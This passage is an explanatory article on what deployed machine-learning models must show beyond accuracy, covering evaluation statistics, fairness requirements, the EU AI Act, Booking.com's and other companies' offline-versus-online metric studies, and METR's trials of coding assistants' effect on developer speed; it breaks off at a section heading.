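# What a deployed machine-learning model must show beyond accuracy: fairness, robustness, explanation, safety and business effect

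## From an accurate model to one that is fit for use

A machine-learning model is a rule for prediction that an algorithm derives from past examples, rather than one that a programmer writes by hand. Banks use these models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, and report its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match what happened.

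Once a model affects people, its users need to know much more than its accuracy. A lender also needs to know whether the model rejects reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another, and whether anyone can explain a rejection to the applicant. A hospital needs to know whether a model built on another hospital's patients still works on its own. In software engineering, a requirement is a condition that a system must meet before anyone uses it. A complete requirement names a quantity, the population on which to measure it, a threshold, and a consequence if the system falls short. People who ask for a "fair" or "robust" model seldom specify all of these. Specifying them takes some statistics, along with some choices that can't be made on statistical grounds.

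### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many models in use are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "has the disease" and "does not have it". The model gives each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system flags every case that scores above a threshold people choose. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes models for road scenes that apply a threshold 41 times for each object, once for every label the object might carry, such as "traffic light" or "red traffic light".

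A confusion matrix is a table that sorts a model's decisions into four counts once the true state of each case is known. True positives are cases with the condition that the model flagged, and false negatives are those it missed. False positives are cases without the condition that it flagged, and true negatives are the remaining cases. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that it flags, and specificity is 100% minus that rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, which is what a doctor or caseworker looking at a flag wants to know.

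Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present. Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and apply it to 1,000 people in two different populations:

| Of 1,000 people | Half have the condition | 4% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 24 |
| False negatives | 200 | 16 |
| False positives | 50 | 96 |
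| True negatives | 450 | 864 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 350, or 86% | 24 of 120, or 20% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 89% |

Positive predictive value equals sensitivity × base rate, divided by the sum of sensitivity × base rate and false positive rate × (1 − base rate). The model is the same in both columns, but in the second, four out of five flags are wrong. Its accuracy is still higher there because most people are healthy and the model correctly leaves most of them unflagged, and even a program that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate.

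Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory criticized this practice in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) because the measure includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those with extremely high false positive rates. It also gives both kinds of error equal weight, even when their consequences differ, as they do for a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan.

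AUROC also does not measure whether a model's scores are accurate as probabilities. If every score is halved, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but a patient whose real risk is 40% now appears to have a risk of 20%. Halving the scores destroys the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the condition. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model that gave everyone in the second population a risk of 4% would match the overall frequency exactly but would not help decide whom to examine.

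### Evidence that a system makes a difference

All of these measures can come from offline evaluation, in which developers run a model on stored data. This is cheap and affects no one, but it cannot show what people will do with the model's output, and the stored data may differ from the data the model receives in use (distribution shift). To find out whether a system improves outcomes, an organisation can run a randomised experiment, or A/B test, which assigns people at random to the new or old system and compares the results. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then differ only in the system they got. When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, experimenters measure a proxy metric instead. They also track guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves.

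Practitioners use both kinds of test. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning a prototype into a working product. Interviewees described checks for distribution shift before release and A/B tests after it. Developers tend to build prototypes in notebooks, interactive documents that show them each intermediate result as they work. In production nobody is watching these results, so automated checks have to replace manual inspection. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work of building these checks "oversight debt". They recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

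You need four more ideas to interpret the result of an experiment. Suppose a group of clinics uses a model to choose which patients get a reminder call. The clinics assign one million patients to the old system and one million to a new one. Under the old system, 5.1% of patients miss their appointment, compared with 5.0% under the new one.

- The effect size is the difference itself, 0.1 percentage points.
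- The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems in truth worked equally well. Here it is about 0.001, far below the customary limit of 0.05, so the result has statistical significance.
- The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about 0.04 to 0.16 points.
- Practical significance is a separate matter. The new system saves about 1,000 appointments per million patients, and whether that justifies its price depends on what an appointment is worth.

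Suppose the clinics then run a small trial of a different system, with 1,000 patients in each group, and missed appointments fall from 7% to 5%. The effect is twenty times as large as the first system's, but the p-value is about 0.06 and the confidence interval runs from a slight worsening to an improvement of four points. A manager who looked only at p-values would adopt the first system and drop the second, even though the second is worth testing in a bigger trial. Halving the size of the effect a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, which matters to a company such as Booking.com that tests many small changes.

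Wagstaff made the same complaint about machine-learning research. Papers often ended with a significance test, which cannot show whether a result matters in practice. Of 148 papers with experiments at a leading conference in 2011, she found only one that interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. In her example, 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. She proposed that researchers report the money, lives or time saved wherever they can. Readers could then see the value of a method that, for example, earned a tyre business $10,000 a year and also spared 300 patients an unnecessary operation. Her count covers a single conference more than a decade ago, and the papers were research whose writers had no customer to satisfy. However, a deployed model can also achieve a better score without producing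 a better outcome.

### Fairness, robustness, explainability and safety

Quality requirements, also called non-functional requirements, are what software engineers call demands on how well a system does its job, rather than what the job is. Speed and security are typical ones for ordinary software. Machine learning has made others more prominent, and their definitions are less settled.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to perform as expected under various conditions. These can be new surroundings, deliberate attacks or wrong labels in the training data, and a model may withstand one but fail under another. Explainability in the strict sense would be a full mathematical account of how an input became an output. No human could follow such an account for a network with millions of parameters, so developers offer partial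 ones, such as a simpler model that imitates the network but may not reflect what the original does. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) defines safety as the absence of failures or conditions that make a system dangerous, which testing cannot strictly prove.

Sanderson and colleagues set out two conflicting definitions of fairness. On the individual view, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the largest share of people, which amounts to maximising overall accuracy. On the group view, the fairest model has similar error rates across groups. Sanderson and colleagues expect overall accuracy to fall as group fairness rises. Two engineers trying to make the same model fairer could therefore change it in opposite ways.

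Interviews suggest that this happens early, in how practitioners understand the word "fairness". Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy. When asked for an example, one said that a model for a Covid-19 dataset is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%. Ten of the 26 said that their organisations kept no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one of those ten said that everything was passed on in internal meetings. Only one participant, a senior data science manager, drew requirements from metrics. Most instead balanced and cleaned the data, which may well help but provides no number to check the result against. The group was fairly junior, averaging about four and a half years of experience,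 and included many researchers, so large companies with dedicated teams may do better. However, the confusion was not limited to one role or region.

The trouble extends beyond fairness. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025), a doctoral thesis that combines interviews, a survey and studies of the car industry, lists three recurring obstacles: the meaning of a quality depends on the domain, standard metrics are missing, and engineers find it hard to trace a quality across the parts of a system. Reliability is hard to trace, for example, because it means running without crashing for the program code but may mean a limit on corrupt records for the training data. A single figure for the whole system would hide both. Regulation alone does not fill the gap. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study of practitioners in the European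 Union, observes that legal writing on data protection states its principles at a high level and gives little guidance on how to apply them in a particular project. The technical literature has good methods for validation and monitoring, but they mostly address performance and stability.

### Writing a requirement that someone can check

Developers leave out some requirements that are easy to state exactly, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Giunchiglia and colleagues checked six advanced models for road scenes against 243 such rules, written in formal logic. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. One model labelled a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. The training data broke some of the rules too. In medicine, a patient's risk of diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five,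 but separately trained models for the two periods may predict otherwise. Writing down such rules takes little effort, and checking predictions against them reveals errors that an average score does not show.

Fairness and robustness need more work because somebody first has to choose what to measure. Habibullah and colleagues offer a template with fields for the definition, the part of the system concerned, the measurement, the target, any conflicts with other requirements, the source and the person responsible. In their worked example, a model that finds lane divisions must reach an F-score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, of 99.99999%. This requirement gives a quantity and a threshold, but it allows only about one error for every five million correct detections. The template has no field for how much test data is needed to show that the model meets the target,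 or for what happens if it doesn't. Five practitioners reviewed the scheme in four interviews and found it useful overall, but three thought it too slow to fill in for every requirement, which is a reason to reserve it for requirements that could stop a release.

An actionable requirement, then, has five parts: a quantity, a population, a threshold, the evidence that will count, and the consequence of failure. Boufaied and colleagues quote a typical vague one, for a loan system that must ensure that applicants "are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Read literally, it forbids the lender to look at income, which they themselves regard as a legitimate ground for a decision. Here is one way to make "the model must be fair" precise for a lender concerned about sex discrimination:

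> Among past borrowers who repaid in full, the share whom the new model would have refused must not differ between women and men by more than 3 percentage points. The lender tests this on records that the developers did not use in training, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the limit. If it does not, the lender keeps its present system. After launch, the lender repeats the test every year and withdraws the model if it fails.

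Each part involves a decision. If the model flags people who will default, the quantity is a false positive rate, and limiting it protects reliable customers from wrongful refusal. The population is past borrowers because a lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them. The test therefore excludes everyone the old rules turned away, and to learn about them the lender would have to grant some loans it would normally refuse. The clause on evidence prevents a model from passing by luck. If the model would refuse about 10% of reliable borrowers, testing 5,000 of each sex gives an interval of about 1.2 points either side of the observed gap, so a gap of up to 1.8 points passes. With 200 of each, the interval is about 6 points either way, and no result could pass.

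The limit of 3 points has no statistical basis. It allows up to 30 extra wrongful refusals for every 1,000 reliable customers of one sex, and someone with the authority to accept that has to sign for it. Using a different measure of fairness might also change the conclusion about the model, since such measures can conflict, as the city of Amsterdam found with its model for screening welfare applications.

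### The European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, some of these qualities are becoming legal requirements. The AI Act, published in July 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Articles 9 to 15 explicitly require accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They address safety by requiring providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, fairness by requiring them to examine data for bias, and explainability by requiring them to make systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Providers must also keep records and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible.

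The Act gives no numerical thresholds for any of this; accuracy, for instance, has to be "appropriate". Technical standards should supply much of the missing detail, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

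The delay was one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

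## Booking.com's models and the bookings they produced

Booking.com is a website for reserving hotels and other accommodation. Its models must predict what visitors want from very little information, because most people travel only once or twice a year and many enter little more than a destination. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes about 150 models the company had deployed. One estimates whether a visitor is planning a family trip, so that the site can remind them to enter the number of children before they choose a hotel without room for the whole family. Others summarise guests' reviews or set the font size on a page.

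Booking.com judges these models by randomised experiment. The main business measure is usually the conversion rate, the share of visitors who make a booking, though some tests look at cancellations or requests to customer service. On these measures, successful machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects, but this comparison leaves out failures, which are common at the company. According to InfoQ (2026), Jabez Eliezer Manuel, an engineer at Booking.com, told a London conference that fewer than a quarter of its 150,000 experiments had succeeded. The experiments date back to 2005, and many probably tested changes that involved no model.

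### Choosing what to predict

Someone has to decide what "flexible" means before training a model to recognise flexible travellers. *Learning to Match*, an earlier paper by the same three employees (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018), uses flexibility about dates as its example. A flexible visitor could be one who looks at more dates than most people do, one who books different dates from those first searched for, or one who would move the trip only for a much better price. Each definition requires different training data and produces a different model.

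Mavridis and colleagues choose between definitions partly by how many visitors the model would affect. A model that picks out very few visitors can't earn much, and what it does earn is hard to detect in an experiment. They also check whether a simple model can clearly beat a trivial one, such as a ranking by popularity, and whether the data closely match the concept the model is meant to capture. Asking visitors whether they know their dates would give the closest match.

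The team also checks for bias. A model that predicts whether people will book the dates they are looking at can learn only from people who booked something, just as a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. To measure this bias, the team trains a second model to tell visitors with a known outcome from those without one. If the second model can do this easily, the two groups differ a lot and the bias is severe. When several definitions of the problem pass these checks, the team tries all of them in experiments. Bernardi and colleagues found that redefining the problem often helped more than refining a model for the old definition. In one case they replaced data on clicks with the text of guests' reviews.

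### Better predictions without better business

Bernardi and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models to see whether better predictions led to better business results. Each pair had a model that had already proved its value in an experiment and a newer model that might replace it. They first measured the improvement offline, using AUROC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for models that rank items. Mean reciprocal rank gives each case a score of 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. They then ran an experiment with both models and measured the change in a business metric.

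The pairs with the largest offline gains did not have the largest business gains, so offline gains were not a good guide. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the study, gives the Pearson correlation between the two as −0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The paper's heading for this part describes offline performance as "just a health check".

Twenty-three pairs, however, are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual method for finding a confidence interval converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and then converts the limits back. With r = −0.1 and n = 23, the 90% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26. The study therefore makes a strong positive relationship unlikely but does not rule out a weak one. Chance variation in the experiments would also have made any real correlation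 look weaker. For example, if half of the variation among the 23 business gains was noise, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.25, which is inside the interval.

The comparison is also between models that already worked and slightly different successors. For these, a better offline score was little help in predicting whether the successor would bring in more business. The result doesn't mean that a model with random predictions would have sold as many rooms.

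### Four possible explanations

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons for this, although the correlation cannot show which of them applied to which pair.

Value saturation means that the product has no more to gain from better predictions. A site that already reminds nearly all parents to enter their children's ages will sell few extra rooms by identifying the rest. Motohashi's 2019 slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduce a chart of successive versions of one recommendation product. Every later version had a statistically significant benefit over the first, but the later ones each added less.

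Segment saturation is a shortage of visitors whom a new model affects. As models improve, the old and new versions agree about most visitors, who see the same page under either one. The remaining visitors may be too few for an experiment to detect a change in behavior. If value is saturated, the team should work on something else, but if the segment is saturated, a better test might find a real benefit.

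The third explanation is an over-optimised proxy. Bookings are rarer than clicks, so developers often train models to increase clicks, hoping that bookings will follow. One Booking.com model recommended hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked, presumably to compare the hotels, but were then overwhelmed by the choice and booked less often. Judged by clicks alone, the model would have looked successful, so a test aimed at clicks needs bookings as a guardrail metric.

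The last explanation is the "uncanny valley", a robotics term for the discomfort people feel when a machine looks almost human. Customers may likewise find it unsettling when a site predicts their plans too well. The paper's example is a destination recommender built with Markov chains, which predict a person's next step from the current one. Of the four explanations, this is the hardest to confirm from bookings, because the records look the same whether a customer left feeling watched or just disliked the suggestion.

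### Slow pages and late answers

A model with better predictions can also lose customers by taking longer to make them. Booking.com measured this effect by artificially slowing its pages without changing any predictions. When pages took about 30% longer to load, conversions fell by about 0.5%. On a site where 5% of visitors book, that would be 250 lost bookings per million visitors. A new model that raised bookings by 0.5% but slowed the page by 30% would leave total bookings roughly unchanged.

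The company therefore keeps its models fast by running copies on many machines, preferring models with fewer parameters, and computing some predictions in advance. Engineers who set an accuracy requirement for a model also need to set a limit on its response time.

A team may wait a long time to learn whether a deployed model's predictions were right. A model might predict, while someone is shopping, whether that person will write a review, but the team can't check the prediction until after the stay, which can be months later. If a model predicts special requests, the team can never check its predictions for visitors who don't book. The team therefore looks at a chart of the model's scores, which is available almost immediately. If the model separates two groups well, the scores usually form two smooth humps with a clear gap between them. Other shapes can reveal a fault, but the chart can't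 prove that the predictions are correct.

### How many visitors an experiment needs

Offline scores and charts help find bad models, but measuring a model's effect on bookings requires an experiment, and detecting a small effect requires a very large one. If the site randomly divides visitors into two groups of n people each, and a share p of them normally book, the difference between the groups' conversion rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).

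Besides the customary 5% limit for significance, experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. That chance is called the power of the test. To meet both conditions, the true difference, δ, has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that chance pulls the result below the line only one time in five. Solving for n gives a useful rule:

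> n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

If 5% of visitors book, a relative improvement of 1% raises the rate to 5.05%, so δ is 0.0005. The formula gives 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0005², or about 3 million visitors in each group. Detecting a change half that size, such as the 0.5% drop caused by the slower pages, takes about 12 million in each.

### Testing only the visitors who are affected

Most models change the page for only some visitors. Including everyone else in the analysis adds noise and dilutes the effect, so Booking.com restricts its comparisons to people whom the change could reach. This is called triggered analysis. Take a model that identifies visitors who are flexible about their destination, so that the site can suggest other cities to them. A test of it could work as follows:

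1. The site leaves out visitors for whom the model lacks the necessary information, and assigns the rest at random to three groups.
2. In the first group, the control group, the model does not run at all.
3. In the second group the model runs, but the site ignores its answer and shows the normal page.
4. In the third group the model runs, and the site suggests other cities to everyone it identifies as flexible.
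5. To measure the effect of the suggestions, analysts compare the visitors identified as flexible in the second and third groups. To measure the cost of the delay, they compare all visitors in the first two groups, who saw the same page at different speeds.

The model has to run in the second group to identify which visitors there to compare with the flexible visitors in the third.

In an experiment to decide whether a new model should replace an old one, the visitors who matter are those for whom the two models give different answers. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time. The new one corrects half of the old one's mistakes, which is 10% of cases, but gets another 5% wrong that the old one had right. The new model's accuracy is 85%, and the two models give different answers in only 15% of cases. The other 85% of visitors see the same page whichever model is used.

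Suppose the new model raises the conversion rate from 5% to 5.05% among the visitors on whom the two disagree, and the rest also book at a rate of 5%. The difference in the size of the test is large:

| | Analysing everyone | Analysing only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate with the old model | 5% | 5% |
| Conversion rate with the new model | 5.0075% | 5.05% |
| Visitors to analyse in each group | 135 million | 3 million |
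| Visitors who must come to the site, per group | 135 million | 20 million |

The models disagree on 15% of visitors, so the site needs 20 million visitors per group to find 3 million on whom they disagree. Triggered analysis cuts the traffic required by a factor of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If segment saturation hides a model's benefit, this test could reveal it.

Analysts must select visitors by what the models predicted before the page appeared, not by what visitors did afterwards, because the page may have influenced their behaviour. They must also convert the measured effect into an effect on the whole site before judging its importance. A 1% improvement for 15% of visitors is only a 0.15% improvement overall.

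### When an improvement pays for itself

Before the test, a company can work out how large an effect it needs. Suppose a site has 100 million visitors a year and earns €10 from each booking, and a new model would cost €400,000 a year to run. The model has to produce 40,000 extra bookings a year to cover its cost, which means raising the conversion rate by 0.04 percentage points.

In a test with 40 million visitors per group, the rate rises from 5% to 5.015%. The p-value is about 0.002, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.025 points. The improvement is almost certainly real, but even an increase at the top of the interval would be worth only about €250,000 a year, so the company should reject the model.

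The company tests a second model with the same running cost on only 100,000 visitors per group, and the rate rises from 5% to 5.1%. The p-value is 0.3, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.29. If the true gain is 0.1 points, the model would earn €1 million a year before costs. The result isn't significant because the test was far too small, with only about an 18% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The formula gives a sample size of 760,000 visitors per group, and the company should run that test before it gives up on the model.

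In both cases, the model pays for itself if the whole confidence interval is above the break-even point of 0.04 points, and doesn't if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the break-even point, the company needs more data. When a new model is cheaper to run than the old one, the company only has to show that bookings fall by no more than a set margin, using a non-inferiority test.

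### Many tests and exaggerated gains

Booking.com has run more than 1,000 experiments at the same time. At that scale, luck alone produces many apparent successes. Even with 20 changes that have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

If a company runs 1,000 experiments, of which 200 test real improvements and 800 test changes that do nothing, tests with 80% power will detect 160 of the real improvements. Of the useless changes, 5% will give significant results, half of them in the right direction, which adds 20 false successes. About one success in nine is false. If the tests are small and have only 18% power, they will detect 36 real improvements but still produce 20 false successes, so more than a third of the successes are false.

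The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, it would require a p-value below 0.00005 and miss most real improvements. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Analysts sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a limit that rises along the list: 5% × 1/1,000 for the first, 5% × 2/1,000 for the second, and so on. They accept the last p-value within its limit and all the smaller ones. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5% or less.

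Small tests also tend to overestimate real improvements when they find them significant. In the test with 100,000 visitors per group, a measured gain must reach about 0.19 points to be significant. If the true gain is 0.1 points, every significant gain is therefore an overestimate, and the average one would be about 0.24 points. With 760,000 visitors per group, the average significant gain would be about 0.11 points.

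A company that adds up the measured gains from all its successful experiments will therefore expect more extra bookings than it gets. Testing each winner again on new visitors gives a fairer estimate, as long as the company uses the second result whether or not it is significant.

### Finding an offline measure that predicts sales

Experiments of this size take time, and developers usually have more ideas than they can test on customers. They need an offline measure to choose the most promising ones, even though such measures were unreliable at Booking.com.

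Airbnb, a rival travel site, has had more success with its metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rises as a model places the listing that the customer booked nearer the top of the search results. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that the company's first neural network in use had the same inputs and training target as the older model it replaced, and bookings did not change. It did show that Airbnb's systems could run a neural network on live traffic. Later versions improved both NDCG and bookings.

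*Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) reports that Airbnb's engineers treated an NDCG gain of 0.3% as a promising sign that an experiment would find a significant increase in bookings. They could rule out making the existing network 50% larger without testing it on customers, because they knew it would raise NDCG by only 0.05% to 0.1%. The measure probably works better at Airbnb partly because it counts uncancelled bookings, which is nearly what the company wants to increase. It also applies to a single product, the search ranking, whereas the 23 pairs at Booking.com came from many products, some with targets only distantly related to a sale, such as a visitor's flexibility about dates.

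The two companies may also have been at different stages. Airbnb's early models had plenty of room to improve, while Booking.com was comparing replacements for models that already worked. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), a study that used simulated users, found that offline measures predicted how well a system performed, but that each further offline gain brought a smaller benefit. This fits with value saturation.

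*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a systematic search for a good offline measure at the German online shop OTTO. The researchers used recommendation models that balanced two offline measures differently. These were recall, the share of relevant products that appear among the top 20 recommendations, and a new measure called OD@20. They then compared the models' scores with customers' behaviour in a large experiment. The best measure depended on which business result the shop wanted. OD@20 predicted how often a click led to a purchase, but the two measures multiplied together best predicted the number of units sold. When the models had to trade one measure for the other, giving up some OD@20 for more recall increased the number of units sold.

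A model's position within a larger system also matters. Advertising systems narrow down a huge number of ads in stages, starting with a rough selection called matching, followed by a first sorting called pre-ranking. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline measures with revenue and generally found a closer relationship at pre-ranking than at matching. However, each point in its charts is one day of a model's use, and extra days of the same model add little information about how models differ, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of points.

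*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) avoided a similar problem when it used stored data to try to predict the results of 39 past experiments. Several predictions were possible for each experiment, but the paper kept only one, because predictions checked against the same result are not independent.

The fewer experiments such a study has, the stronger a correlation must be to be statistically significant. With 20 experiments it has to be at least 0.44, and with 39 about 0.32. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* used 114 experiments at Amazon, which lowers the threshold to 0.18. To compare so many pairs of ranking models, Amazon used interleaving, which mixes the results of two models into one list and records which model's suggestions people buy. Each customer in effect compares the two models directly, so differences between customers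 add less noise than in an ordinary A/B test.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), published seven years after Booking.com's study, describes how GitHub compared five offline benchmarks with A/B test results for a very different product, its programming assistant. The comparison covered only 20 candidate models. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because they were examining many pairs of measures at once. For one generation of the model, the correlation between a benchmark score and the number of suggestions users dismissed had a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09. For the next generation, the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.34, which includes zero. Another correlation was positive for one generation and negative for the other. The researchers concluded that their benchmarks offered ideas to test but no validated way to rank models.

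*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a research review, concludes that offline measures can predict business value but that each company has to check this for its own product, which fits all of these cases. Bernardi and colleagues also warn against applying their result too widely. Booking.com's customers return rarely, cannot undo a bad stay, and compete for a limited number of rooms, none of which is true of people choosing songs or films. The correlation of −0.1 is therefore weak evidence about other businesses, although any of them could repeat the comparison with its own past experiments.

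Copying Booking.com's experiments is harder for an organisation with fewer people to test on. If a hospital had 2,000 patients in each group and 5% of them normally suffered a complication, it could reliably detect a model's benefit only if the rate fell to about 3%.

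## Coding assistants: benchmark scores, users' impressions and measured work

A company that buys an AI tool for its programmers has far fewer people to experiment on than Booking.com, so it usually relies on evidence that is easier to get. Coding assistants use a language model to write or change software on request, and current ones can work as agents that read a project's files, edit them and run tests without supervision. Their makers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a standard way, and the company can ask its own programmers whether the tool helps. Neither the scores nor the programmers' answers show directly whether people spend less time producing software that the company will accept.

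### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long coding work took in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. The speeds it found are out of date, because the participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed. The trial still matters because it recorded both how long the work took and how long the participants thought it took.

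For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects. The developers had an average of five years' experience on these projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, at about two hours each, and reported their own working time.

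Fixing the list of tasks before the draw was important because someone with an AI tool might split one job into three, or write longer code for the same result. A count of jobs or lines would then rise without any saving of time.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
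| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so people have little chance in everyday work to correct a mistaken belief about AI's effect on their speed. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions. Some said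 that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it seemed quicker.

Developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the tasks, so a manager who judged the same trial by lines of code would have reached the opposite conclusion and seen a large gain.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite two in which developers completed set exercises 56% and 21% faster, and three studies of everyday work in which output rose by 14% to 51%. One of the exercises was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in models' training data. The studies of everyday work measured only volume, by counting lines, saved changes or proposed changes. Becker and colleagues think the developers' familiarity with the code, and the size and age of the projects, contributed to the slowdown in METR's study. That slowdown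 is therefore compatible with the earlier results, and with large gains for people who are starting a small project or working on code they don't know.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither speed-up is statistically significant, but the change from the first trial's 19% slowdown to the returning developers' 18% speed-up is harder to attribute to chance. If the two results were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

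METR nevertheless considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

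Randomisation can't correct for this, because it happens after the developers have chosen their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take two hours with or without AI, and three take six hours without it but two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 32 hours to 20, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial includes only tasks that take two hours either way, so it shows no saving.

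The study had smaller problems too. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them, and an hour saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than an hour's wages. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

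Users' estimates from that period are much higher. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, published by VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart showing that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. They may have been right, since the tools had improved and value is not the same as speed. However, participants in the 2025 trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

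Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants also could not choose their tasks. But the pilot covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and because everyone had AI, it measures the benefit of upgrading the model but not the benefit of using AI at all.

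### Passing the tests

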